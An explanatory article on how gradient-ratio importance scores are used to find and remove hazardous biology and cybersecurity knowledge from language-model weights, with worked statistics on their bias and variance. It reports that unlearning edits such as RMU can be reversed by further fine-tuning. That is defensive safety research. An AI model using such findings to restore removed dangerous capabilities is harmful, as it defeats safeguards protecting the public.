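# How reliable are gradient-ratio scores for locating hazardous knowledge in a model's weights?

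## Why anyone looks for hazardous knowledge in particular weights

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A gradient-ratio score compares how much a single weight matters for one collection of text with how much it matters for another. In AI safety work, the first collection covers something dangerous, such as engineering viruses, and the second covers ordinary subjects. Researchers then edit the weights with the highest scores, hoping to remove the dangerous knowledge from a large language model while preserving its other abilities.

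### Hazardous knowledge and its stand-in

Hazardous knowledge, in this literature, is information that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A complete public test of this knowledge would also serve as a manual for attackers. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore asked about research that leads up to the dangerous material, topics next to it, and components that go into it. Their test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Random guessing would score 25%.

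Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, scored 63.7% on the biology questions and 44.0% on the cybersecurity ones when Li and colleagues tested it. GPT-4 scored 82.2% and 55.3%. A removal method succeeds on this measure if it lowers the score to about 25% without changing scores on general tests. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

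### Unlearning, and the two sets of examples

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data, or a chosen ability, while keeping the rest. The strictest version, exact unlearning, requires the edited model to be statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the data (Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Retraining a large language model for every removal costs too much. The standard is also hard to apply to hazardous knowledge, because nobody has a list of the training documents from which a model learned virology.

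So the developer works from two sets of examples. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents the abilities to keep. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the scientific papers on which they based their own questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub by keyword and had a language model filter the results. They also collected harmless biology papers and programming texts as retain sets, but used Wikitext, a general collection of encyclopedia text, because their unlearning method worked better with it. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses the same pairing two years later.

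Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), scrambles a model's internal activity on forget text and holds it steady on retain text. It lowered Zephyr-7B's overall score on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but the virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would score. With Wikitext as the retain set, the training had little information to distinguish harmless virology from the dangerous kind. Ratio scores have the same weakness, because their denominator measures importance only for the text in the retain set.

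### Why edit few weights

Many unlearning methods adjust the entire model, which also damages abilities it should keep. Li and colleagues tested SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 63.7% to 43.8%, still well above chance, and its MMLU score fell by seven points. In *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026) attribute both incomplete forgetting and collateral damage to methods failing to find the weights most responsible for the unwanted material. If those weights made up one percent of the model, a developer could change them and leave the rest alone.

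Researchers also hope that locating the knowledge will let them delete it, since existing methods seem only to hide it. The usual test is relearning, which means training the edited model a little further to see whether the removed knowledge comes back. Li and colleagues applied RMU to a seven-billion-weight model and then trained it on the cybersecurity forget set, and its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. The knowledge may have been hidden, or the forget set may have taught it again. Reteaching is less likely to explain a later result from *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, in which Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to a Qwen3.5 model and then gave it ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens (word fragments). Its score on the biology questions rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the untouched model's 83.2%, so most of the knowledge was presumably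 still there after RMU.

Whether such knowledge sits in a small group of weights is a separate, disputed question. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that no one has a true map of which weights store what in an ordinary model, so there is nothing to check a method's choices against. One way around this is to decide during training where the knowledge will go, then cut that part out afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports experiments with this approach on models of 64 million and 254 million weights, which are too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. A developer whose model has already been trained in the usual way cannot do this, and must either rebuild part of the model, as Jin and colleagues do, or search the existing weights for the knowledge.

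### From a gradient to a measure of importance

The search starts with one weight and one example, such as a passage of text. The loss on that passage measures how badly the model predicts it. If raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.003, the loss has changed three times as much as the weight, so the per-example gradient is 3. On a second passage, the same increase might lower the loss from 1.500 to 1.497, which gives a gradient of −3.

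Both passages depend on the weight equally strongly, in opposite directions. The plain average of the two gradients is 0, which would make the weight look irrelevant. Squaring first avoids this: the average of 9 and 9 is 9. For weight *i* and *n* examples, with *g* for the per-example gradient, this mean-squared gradient is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_{i,k}^2$$

Researchers also call it the diagonal empirical Fisher information. "Diagonal" means that each weight gets its own number and interactions between weights are ignored. "Empirical" means that the gradients come from the text in the data, whereas the true Fisher information uses outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. Squaring has to come before adding, and this order is easy to get wrong. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that popular software libraries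 add up the gradients of a whole batch of examples before squaring the sum, so that a 3 and a −3 cancel.

One argument for reading this number as a weight's importance is that it reflects sensitivity. The diagonal of the Fisher information measures how much a model's output would change if each weight moved slightly. At the end of training, it also approximates the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weight leaves its trained value. The empirical version is a cruder substitute, and van de Ven notes that specialists in optimization have warned against it.

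A second argument for using the squared gradient comes from estimating the effect of removing a weight. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) define importance as the squared change in loss from removing part of the network. Setting a weight of size *w* to zero moves it by −*w*, so the loss changes by roughly −*gw*. Squaring that gives *g*²*w*², which is the squared gradient multiplied by the square of the weight. In image-recognition networks, they measured a correlation above 93% between their approximation and a reliable estimate of true importance. However, they scored whole filters, which are groups of many weights, so the figure may not carry over to single weights in a language model.

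Practitioners usually average over a few hundred or a few thousand examples, according to *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025). That is enough for some purposes. When van de Ven used Fisher information to protect old skills while a small image network learned new ones, accuracy was 84.6% with 500 examples and 84.9% with the full training data, a difference within the experiment's noise. But that method uses each weight's importance only to set the strength of a penalty on changing the weight, and never divides by the importance.

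### Why divide

Ranking weights only by their importance on the forget set would also select those that handle grammar, punctuation and common words, because a passage about a virus depends heavily on them too. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) considers the crudest version of this approach, which sets every weight with any importance on the forget set to zero. This would cause forgetting but also wreck the model, since most weights have some importance there and many of the important ones also matter for other data. Jin and colleagues describe the same problem with "experts", which are separate blocks of weights in some language models. The experts most active on hazardous text tend to be active on all text.

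Dividing by importance on the retain set is meant to cancel what the two sets have in common. If some feature of the network makes all of a weight's gradients ten times larger, both mean-squared gradients grow a hundredfold and their ratio stays put. Three invented weights show the effect on a ranking:

| Weight | Forget importance | Retain importance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for all text | 9 | 9 | 1 |
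| Used mainly for virology | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Hardly used for anything | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 40 |

Ranking by forget importance alone puts the general-purpose weight first. Ranking by the ratio puts it last, as intended, but puts first a weight that hardly affects either set. Many methods guard against this by adding a small number, called a damping constant, to the denominator so that the ratio can't become extremely large. Adding 0.01 cuts the third ratio to about 1.9 and leaves the second at about 18.

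### What can go wrong with an estimate

The table treats the importances as known. A developer only has estimates, and it takes a few statistical terms to describe how estimates miss.

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at a fixed true value, and its bias is the difference between its average guess and that value. If the weight above, with gradients of 3 and −3, has a gradient of 3, −3, 1 or −1 equally often across all retain text, its true retain importance is the average of 9, 9, 1 and 1, which is 5. The pair of passages above gave 9. Over many random pairs, the estimate is 1 a quarter of the time, 5 half the time and 9 a quarter of the time. These estimates average 5, so the bias is zero.

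Individual estimates still vary around the mean. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 8, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.8. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.57. It has no units, so we can use it to compare weights whose gradients differ enormously in size.

If the forget importance is 45, the true score is 45 divided by 5, or 9. Even if the developer knows the forget importance exactly, the three possible estimates of the denominator give scores of 45, 9 and 5, which average 17 when weighted by their frequencies. An unbiased estimate of the denominator therefore produces a ratio that is, on average, nearly double the true one, because underestimating the denominator by 4 adds 36 to the score, while overestimating it by 4 subtracts only 4.

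Kurtosis describes how heavy a distribution's tails are, or how much of its spread comes from rare, extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The gradients in the example have a kurtosis of 1.64, so their tails are lighter than those of a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. Another weight might have a gradient of 0 on 19 passages out of 20 and 10 or −10 on the rest. Its true importance is also 5, but its kurtosis is 20. About nine in ten random pairs of passages would include none with a nonzero gradient, so the developer would estimate the importance as zero and have to divide by zero.

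In practice, people estimate importance from more than two passages, and larger samples shrink these errors. But a language model has billions of weights, and a method that edits only the highest-scoring ones will tend to favor those whose scores came out too high by chance. Anyone who wants to edit a model this way therefore needs to know how large the errors are at the sample sizes people use, whether removal is unreliable because of them or for some other reason, and what a developer can do about the errors.

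## How the ratio scores are computed

Computing a ratio score and acting on it takes six steps. A developer draws a sample of forget examples and a sample of retain examples, computes every weight's gradient on each example, averages the results into one importance per weight for each set, and divides each weight's forget importance by its retain importance. The developer then uses a threshold to choose which weights to edit, and edits them. Published methods differ at almost every step, and some of the differences change which weights score highest.

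The samples can be small. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) ran some of their experiments with forget sets of only 32 passages, each 200 tokens long, and took their retain set from Wikitext. One forward and one backward pass through the model per passage gives a gradient for every weight. The ratio score for weight *i* is $R_i = F_i^f / F_i^r$, where $F_i^f$ is the weight's mean-squared gradient on the forget set and $F_i^r$ is the same quantity on the retain set.

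### Selective synaptic dampening

Foster and colleagues designed selective synaptic dampening (SSD) for image classifiers. It selects weight *i* when

$$F_i^f > \alpha F_i^D$$

where $F_i^D$ is the mean-squared gradient over the full training data and α is a threshold that the developer sets. SSD then multiplies each selected weight by

$$\beta_i = \min\left(\lambda \frac{F_i^D}{F_i^f},\ 1\right)$$

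The second setting, λ, controls how strongly the weights shrink, and the cap at 1 prevents a large λ from making any weight bigger. Foster and colleagues wanted a gradual edit, in which a weight just over the threshold shrinks less than one far above it, but how gradual the edit is depends on the settings. A selected weight has a ratio $F_i^D / F_i^f$ below 1/α, so its multiplier is always below λ/α, and the cap has no effect unless λ is larger than α. With α = 10 and λ = 1, which they used for classes of CIFAR-100 (a collection of small images in 100 classes), every selected weight loses more than 90% of its size.

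SSD's denominator includes the forget data. Foster and colleagues chose this for speed: a developer can compute $F^D$ once after training, discard the training data, and reuse the result for every later removal. They argue that the substitution hardly matters because the forget set is usually a tiny part of the whole. We can derive how tiny it has to be. If forget examples make up a share *p* of the training data, then $F_i^D = pF_i^f + (1-p)F_i^r$, and SSD's ratio becomes

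$$\frac{F_i^f}{F_i^D} = \frac{R_i}{pR_i + 1 - p}$$

This ratio can't exceed 1/*p*. When the forget set is one class of CIFAR-100, *p* is 1%, and α = 10 selects weights whose forget importance is more than 11 times their retain importance. When the forget set is one of 20 equal classes, *p* is 5%, and the same α requires a ratio above 19. When *p* is 10%, α = 10 selects no weights. Changing *p* doesn't affect how the weights are ranked, but it does change the forget-to-retain ratio that a given α requires. For a language model, the hazardous share of the training text is probably so small that the limit of 1/*p* would rarely matter, and few developers have the compute to calculate $F^D$ over trillions of tokens anyway.

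A loss-free variant of SSD works without knowing the right answer for each example. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, measure how strongly a weight affects the squared length of the model's output vector, $f(x_k)$:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x_k)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weight's value. Ω replaces *F* in the same selection and shrinking rules. It averages absolute gradients instead of squared ones, so thresholds set for *F* can't be reused directly. If a weight's gradients are ten times larger on forget examples than on the full data, its ratio is 10 under Ω and 100 under *F*.

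The results of the loss-free experiments also depend heavily on the threshold, α. When Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup removed the "rocket" class from a CIFAR-100 classifier with α = 1, accuracy on the other classes fell from about 76% to 17%. Between α = 5 and α = 25, the model forgot rockets completely and kept at least 74.7% accuracy on the other classes. At α = 50, accuracy on rockets was still 72%, compared with 81% before the edit.

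### Selective pruning

A score can also apply to neurons, each of which has thousands of weights in a large model. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, use no gradients. They look at a neuron's activation, which is the number it outputs for a given input and is close to zero most of the time. They tried four measures of importance: how often the activation is positive, its mean absolute value, its root mean square, and its standard deviation. Whichever measure *I* they use, the score of neuron *j* is

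$$S_j = \frac{I_j^f}{I_j^r + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a damping constant. They delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting the attached weights to zero. Then they recompute all the scores on the damaged model before deleting the next 2%, because other neurons sometimes take over the work of deleted ones.

The forget set was computer code and the retain set was general text. The choice of measure made little difference in the feed-forward layers of Meta's OPT language models but a substantial difference in Meta's Galactica models. Mean absolute activation was the most reliable measure overall.

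### GRIN

GRIN, the method of Anjarlekar and Pombra, scores individual weights in language models. It averages the gradients over each set first and then takes absolute values. With $\bar g_i^f$ and $\bar g_i^r$ for the two averages, the score is

$$S_i = \frac{|\bar g_i^f|}{|\bar g_i^r| + \varepsilon}$$

The damping constant ε is the 5th percentile of the average retain gradient's magnitude, $|\bar g^r|$, over all weights. Damping halves the score of a weight exactly at that percentile and has a smaller effect on the 95% of weights above it.

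Anjarlekar and Pombra select the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of weights, whichever works best for the task. They add random noise to these weights, then train the model to forget by updating only them. Even the smallest selection covers about 1.4 billion weights in a seven-billion-weight model, far more than the roughly 1% that would make an edit local.

GRIN never squares individual gradients, so opposite gradients cancel out. This is consistent with Anjarlekar and Pombra's goal of moving the weights in a direction that raises the average forget loss and leaves the average retain loss unchanged. For a small step, the change in an average loss depends only on the average gradient.

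### Methods that use the score without a mask

FILA, by Cha and colleagues, uses the plain ratio $R_i$, with no damping constant in its formula. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, here called *U* and *V*, whose product is added to it. LoRA normally starts from random values. FILA instead chooses starting values so that *UV* reproduces the high-scoring entries of *W* as closely as possible:

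$$\min_{U,V} \sum_{i,j}\left(R_{ij}\,(W-UV)_{ij}\right)^2$$

It then subtracts *UV* from the frozen matrix, so that the model as a whole is unchanged, and trains only *U* and *V* to forget.

This minimization has no direct solution, so Cha and colleagues give every entry in a row the same importance, the square root of the sum of the row's ratios. A standard matrix factorization then gives the answer. But one exploded ratio now affects its entire row. If a row has 4,096 entries and every ratio is 1 except for one faulty value of 10,000, the sum rises from 4,096 to 14,095, and every entry counts 1.9 times as much as it should.

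VILA replaces the mean-squared gradients in FILA with variances. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fisher Information Estimation and Efficiency for LoRA-based LLM Unlearning*, subtract the squared mean on both sides of the division:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_f(g_i)}{\operatorname{Var}_r(g_i)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(g_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n g_{i,k}^2 - \bar g_i^{\,2}$$

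To avoid computing gradients for the full model, they also attach a small random adapter. They calculate the variance of the gradients in *U* and in *V*, then use the product of the two in place of the variance in *W*. For a seven-billion-weight model, this reduces the storage for the importance values from 25 gigabytes to 0.3.

The shortcut fits poorly with the rest of the method. The variance of a product of two independent quantities generally equals the product of their variances only if both quantities have a mean of zero. Kim and colleagues subtract the mean because they believe it isn't zero. In their tests on a 1.5-billion-weight model, subtracting the mean worked better without the shortcut than with it.

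PerTA, from Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, starts with a different editing technique. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set, records how far each weight moved, and subtracts those movements from the model that needs to forget. This tends to remove too much. PerTA therefore multiplies each movement by the forget set's share of the total gradient:

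$$P_i = \frac{|\bar g_i^f|^\tau + \varepsilon}{|\bar g_i^f|^\tau + |\bar g_i^r|^\tau + 2\varepsilon}$$

The exponent τ is 1 in one version and 2 in the other. If ε is negligible and the ratio of the two terms is ρ, the share equals ρ/(1 + ρ). The share ranks the weights in the same order as the ratio but stays below 1. A ratio of 20 gives a share of 0.952, and a ratio of 2,000 gives 0.9995, so a badly overestimated ratio does limited harm. Cai and colleagues call the version with τ = 2 a Fisher approximation, but their formula squares the gradient of the average loss, so opposite gradients cancel before they are squared.

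### The same four weights under three formulas

Suppose each of four weights has only two possible gradients on forget passages, both equally common, and two on retain passages. We know these values exactly, so there is no sampling error. The table gives each weight's ratio of mean-squared gradients (as in FILA), ratio of variances (as in VILA, without its shortcut) and ratio of absolute mean gradients (as in GRIN, without damping).

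| Weight | Forget gradients | Retain gradients | Mean-squared ratio | Variance ratio | Absolute-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 6, 2 | 2, 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| L | 4, −4 | 2, 0 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| M | 20, 0 | 11, −9 | 2.0 | 1 | 10 |
| N | 4, 2 | 4, 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

For weight K, the mean-squared gradient is (36 + 4)/2 = 20 on the forget set and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 on the retain set, so the ratio is 10. The forget gradients have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4, and the retain gradients have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so the ratio of means and the ratio of variances are both 4.

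A developer who could edit only one weight would choose K, L or M, depending on the formula. Weight L has the highest variance ratio because its effect on the forget loss varies so much between passages, but its absolute-mean ratio is zero because those effects cancel. Weight M ranks first under the absolute-mean formula only because its retain gradients nearly cancel. Changing M would greatly affect the loss on individual retain passages, lowering it on some and raising it on others. PerTA would rank the four weights in the same order as the absolute-mean ratio.

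The formulas estimate different quantities, so their rankings would differ even with perfect data. More examples would only make each score more precise.

### Averaging before squaring

A developer can also switch from one of these quantities to another by accident. Say a weight's per-example gradients have mean μ and variance σ². The average of their squares is, in expectation,

$$E[g^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

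Now suppose that the software averages the gradients in a batch of *B* randomly chosen examples and squares the result. A batch average has the same mean, μ, but its variance is only σ²/*B*, so

$$E[\bar g_B^{\,2}] = \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

*On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) reports this mistake in the reference code for SSD and its loss-free variant. The code was probably written this way for convenience. Van de Ven explains that PyTorch, the software library most researchers use, normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Getting individual gradients that way requires processing examples one at a time, which raised the total training time in one of his experiments from 58 seconds to 100.

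Lanyon and colleagues used batches of 64. At that size, the formula above reduces the forget importance of weight L in the table from 16 to 0.25, but that of weight K only from 20 to 16.1. The ratio of batched importances is 39.6 for M, 15.8 for K, 2.2 for N and 0.25 for L. This changes the ranking from K, L, M, N to M, K, N, L, which is the ranking by absolute means. A developer who believes the code computes mean-squared gradients would in effect be using a score closer to GRIN's.

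Batching also leaves fewer observations. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, which make eight batches of up to 64, so the code averages eight squared numbers instead of 500. The result also depends on how the examples are shuffled. If four passages have gradients of 3, 3, −3 and −3, the correct importance is 9, but batches of two give 9 only if they pair equal values, and 0 if they pair opposite ones. SSD's inventors reported no variation between runs because they considered the method deterministic, but with this code, two runs on the same trained model can select different weights. Lanyon and colleagues fixed the error by squaring each example's gradient separately. They kept the old value of α but note that the corrected method needs a new one.

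The error did very little harm in van de Ven's experiments on protecting old skills. On the harder of his two image tasks, accuracy was 83.4% with batches of 128 and 83.3% with individual squaring, although the best setting for the penalty's strength differed greatly between the two. That method multiplies every importance by an adjustable constant, which can make up for a change in scale. Batching also leaves ratio scores unchanged if the means are negligible and both sets use the same batch size, because it divides both the numerator and the denominator by *B*. But if a developer uses batches of 16 for a small forget set and 64 for the retain set, all the scores come out four times too high. This can change which weights pass a fixed threshold like SSD's, but not which weights a top-20% rule selects.

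The protection fails when the squared mean makes up a significant share of the mean-squared gradient, and batching increases that share. For a weight whose mean gradient is a tenth of its standard deviation, the share rises from 1% with single examples to half with batches of 100.

Passage length also affects the scores in language models, because each passage is already a batch of tokens whose gradients are combined before squaring. If the loss is averaged over tokens, longer passages give smaller squared gradients, because more of the token-level variation cancels. If the loss is summed over tokens, as in Cha and colleagues' formula, longer passages give larger squared gradients. Either way, a weight would have different importances for a forget set of long scientific papers and a retain set of short encyclopedia entries, even if it played the same role in processing both. Cutting all passages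 to the same length would remove this difference.

### Gradients from the data or from the model's predictions

Researchers often justify squared gradients by pointing to Fisher information, but SSD, FILA and VILA don't compute the true version of it. For an input $x_k$, a model gives a probability $p(y \mid x_k)$ to every possible output *y*. The true Fisher information averages over all those outputs, in proportion to the model's own probabilities:

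$$F_i^{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{y} p(y \mid x_k)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_k)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

The empirical version uses only the output that appears in the data. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, stress that despite its name, this isn't a sample estimate of the true Fisher information, because the outputs come from the data instead of the model's predicted distribution. Adding more data doesn't fix that. The two versions agree if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, but Kunstner and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in practice.

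For example, suppose a model can continue a sentence with "toxin" (probability 0.9) or "protein" (probability 0.1). For a weight that directly controls the log-odds between the two words, the gradient of the loss is −0.1 if the next word is "toxin" and 0.9 if it is "protein". The true Fisher information is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The empirical version is also 0.09 if the next word in the text is "toxin" nine times out of ten. But it is 0.01, nine times too small, if the next word is always "toxin", and 0.81, nine times too large, if it is always "protein".

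The empirical version therefore mixes the model's sensitivity to the weight with how wrong its predictions are. The resulting errors may not cancel in a ratio score, because the model may be right more often than its probabilities imply on one set and less often on the other. A model that has memorized its forget texts, for instance, might give the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and be right every time. If its probabilities on the retain set are accurate, the weight in the example would get a score nine times too low, even though the model has memorized the forget material.

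This weakens the case for SSD, which Foster and colleagues base on the link between Fisher information and the curvature of the loss. Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical version doesn't generally capture this curvature. In a simple linear regression, using it to guide training gave worse steps than ordinary gradient descent. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) likewise calls the empirical version considerably less useful for measuring curvature. These criticisms concern optimization, where the exact shape of the loss may matter more than it does for ranking weights.

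Computing the true version exactly takes a separate gradient for every possible output. That was easy for van de Ven, whose tasks had two classes each, but a language model chooses between tens of thousands of tokens. Drawing one output at random from the model's predictions and using its gradient takes less computation and gives an unbiased estimate. On his harder task, accuracy was 83.8% with sampled outputs and 83.3% with outputs from the data, both below the exact version. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.7 points, so the two don't clearly differ. Sampling took no longer than using the data. Van de Ven recommends that people short of computing power use fewer examples and compute the Fisher information exactly, but sampling is the realistic choice with a language model's vocabulary.

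### Is the mean gradient error or signal?

When outputs are sampled from the model's own predictions, the average gradient is zero for every input. In the example above, 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The mean-squared gradient then equals the variance, so the choice between FILA's formula and VILA's doesn't matter. Sampling also makes the batch problem easier. Because μ = 0, multiplying the squared batch average by *B* gives the right answer on average, although each batch still provides only one observation.

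The average gradient on real text isn't guaranteed to be zero. Training pushes it towards zero over the whole training set, but the average over a selected part can be far from zero. Kim and colleagues base their correction on this. They argue that Fisher information is a variance, which equals the mean-squared gradient only if the mean gradient is zero. A forget set differs from the training data as a whole, so they conclude that its mean gradient isn't zero and that FILA's importance values are inaccurate.

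A mean-squared gradient isn't a variance, but that doesn't make the variance a better measure of importance. A weight with a gradient of 5 on every forget passage is an excellent candidate for editing, because raising it by 0.001 makes the model worse on all of them. Yet the variance of its gradient is zero, and so is its VILA score. The error is more dangerous for a weight with a gradient of 5 on every retain passage. Its variance is also zero, but that variance is in the denominator, so the score would become extremely large and the developer would edit a weight that affects everything the model is supposed to keep.

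Under both reasons for using squared gradients, sensitivity and the estimated effect of removing a weight, these steady effects count as importance, so the mean is signal. Subtracting it might still help. All the papers in a virology forget set share a format and a style, which might produce a similar gradient on every passage, while the facts differ from paper to paper and would contribute more to the variance. The mean would then partly reflect how scientists write, and removing it would bring the score closer to measuring the knowledge itself. A retain set of harmless biology papers would address the same problem more directly, because the shared style would also raise the denominator.

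Kim and colleagues tested the mean on its own with a ratio of absolute mean gradients, which is GRIN's score without the damping constant. They used the 1.5-billion-weight model and a set of facts about fictitious authors. With one common training loss, the ratio improved their measure of forgetting by 1.93 on average, nearly as much as VILA (2.06) and much more than FILA (0.63), which would be very unlikely if the mean were only error.

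In the same study, subtracting the mean did help when it was the only change made to FILA. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) later reported that FILA did slightly to clearly better than VILA on average, for both models and both training losses tested, but its version of VILA includes the adapter shortcut, which may explain the difference. Most plausibly, the mean and the variance both carry information about the forget set. Subtracting the mean measures variation between passages instead of total effect, so a developer who does this should check that the weights with the smallest retain variance don't also have large retain means.

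## How large the bias and variance are

All of these formulas estimate importance from samples, so every score contains sampling error. No published study seems to have measured that error for hazardous knowledge in a large language model, but we can derive it from the number of examples and the distribution of the gradients. The derivation treats the forget and retain sets as random samples. This fits the retain set, which represents everything else the model should be able to do, and it fits a forget set in which a few hundred papers represent all of virology. If a developer only wants to remove those papers, the forget set is complete and all the sampling error comes from the retain set, in the denominator.

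### Expanding the ratio

Suppose a developer samples *n* forget examples and *m* retain examples independently. Each estimated importance equals the true one multiplied by one plus a relative error. If we call this error *a* for the forget set and *b* for the retain set, the estimated score is

$$\hat R = R\,\frac{1+a}{1+b} \approx R\,(1+a)(1-b+b^2)$$

The approximation works when *b* is small. Mean-squared gradients are unbiased, so *a* and *b* both average to zero, and their product does too because the samples are independent. But *b*² is never negative, so it averages to the variance of *b* rather than to zero.

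Let $c_f$ and $c_r$ be the coefficients of variation of the squared gradient on a single forget example and a single retain example. Averaging over *m* examples divides the squared coefficient by *m*, which gives

$$\text{relative bias} \approx \frac{c_r^2}{m}, \qquad \text{relative variance} \approx \frac{c_f^2}{n} + \frac{c_r^2}{m}$$

Only the retain set biases the score, because errors in the forget-set numerator average out. Both sets add variance, so a retain set of 10,000 passages can't remove the variance from a forget set of 32.

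The squared coefficient depends on the fourth power of the gradient:

$$c^2 = \frac{E[g^4]}{(E[g^2])^2} - 1$$

If the weight's average gradient is zero, the fraction is the kurtosis, so *c*² equals the kurtosis minus 1. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that kurtosis is never below 1 and doesn't change when all the values are multiplied by the same number. So the relative error depends on how much a weight's squared gradients vary between examples relative to their average, not on how large the gradients are. For a weight whose gradient is always 3 or −3, the kurtosis is 1, *c*² is 0, and a single passage gives the exact importance.

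The expansion is inaccurate for very small samples. In the earlier example, the weight with gradients of 3, −3, 1 and −1 has a kurtosis of 1.64, so the formula predicts a bias of 0.64/2, or 32%, for two retain passages. The true bias was 89%, because the average score was 17 instead of 9.

### If the gradients are normal

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so *c*² is 2 for a weight whose gradients are normal with a mean of zero. We can also find the exact distribution of the score in this case. The ratio of two independent averages of squared normal variables, each divided by its true value, follows an F distribution with *n* and *m* degrees of freedom. The estimated score is the true score multiplied by such a variable. The average multiplier is

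$$E\left[\frac{\hat R}{R}\right] = \frac{m}{m-2}$$

if *m* is above 2, and infinite otherwise. The variance is infinite if *m* is 4 or less. The table gives the exact results when both sets have the same size, with the standard deviation as a share of the true score.

| Examples in each set | Bias | Standard deviation | 90% of scores are within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33% | 125% | 3.4 |
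| 32 | 6.7% | 40% | 1.8 |
| 128 | 1.6% | 18% | 1.34 |
| 512 | 0.4% | 9% | 1.16 |

With 128 examples in each set, the expansion gives almost exactly the same figures. With 8, it predicts a bias of 25% and a standard deviation of 71%, both too low.

If gradients are normally distributed, a ratio of mean-squared gradients is fairly reliable at ordinary sample sizes. A forget set of 32 passages, the size that Cha and colleagues used in some experiments, adds a standard deviation of 25% even if the retain set is unlimited. An error of that size matters little for a weight whose true score is 20. The bias is also harmless if it is the same for every weight, because multiplying all the scores by 1.016 doesn't change their order.

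Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many examples, so greater precision requires much more computation. Kim and colleagues timed the scoring step of FILA, which uses this ratio, on a seven-billion-weight model. Scoring took 0.25 GPU hours when the forget set was 1% of the data and 9.1 hours when it was 10%. Retraining the model without the forget data took about 2.1 hours in that experiment.

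### If a few examples dominate

Heavier-tailed gradients require far more data. At a kurtosis of 100, *c*² is 99. With 128 examples in each set, the expansion gives a bias of 99/128, or 77%, and a standard deviation of 124%. To bring the standard deviation back down to 18%, the developer would need about 6,300 examples in each set.

The figures of 77% and 124% aren't reliable, because they violate the assumption behind them. The relative error *b* now has a standard deviation of 0.88, so it is no longer small, and the terms that the expansion drops can be larger than those it keeps. Two invented weights show how far off the result can be:

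- Weight P has a gradient of 10 or −10 on one retain passage in 100, and 0.1 or −0.1 on the others. Its kurtosis is 98.
- Weight Q has a gradient of 33 or −33 on one retain passage in 10,000, and 1 or −1 on the others. Its kurtosis is 97.

The expansion predicts a bias of about 75% for both P and Q. But 28% of random samples of 128 passages contain none of P's large gradients. In those samples, the developer estimates P's importance as 0.01 instead of 1.01, so its score is 101 times the true one. Even if the numerator is exact, P's average score over all samples is about 29 times the true one. For Q, 99% of samples contain no large gradient, but the estimated importance is then 1 instead of 1.11, so its average score is only about 10% too high.

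Both weights have rare, extreme gradients, but only P has almost no gradient the rest of the time. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* notes that it is somewhat misleading to treat kurtosis as a measure of heavy tails alone, because a high value usually also reflects a sharper peak. In a denominator, the peak is the dangerous part if it lies close to zero.

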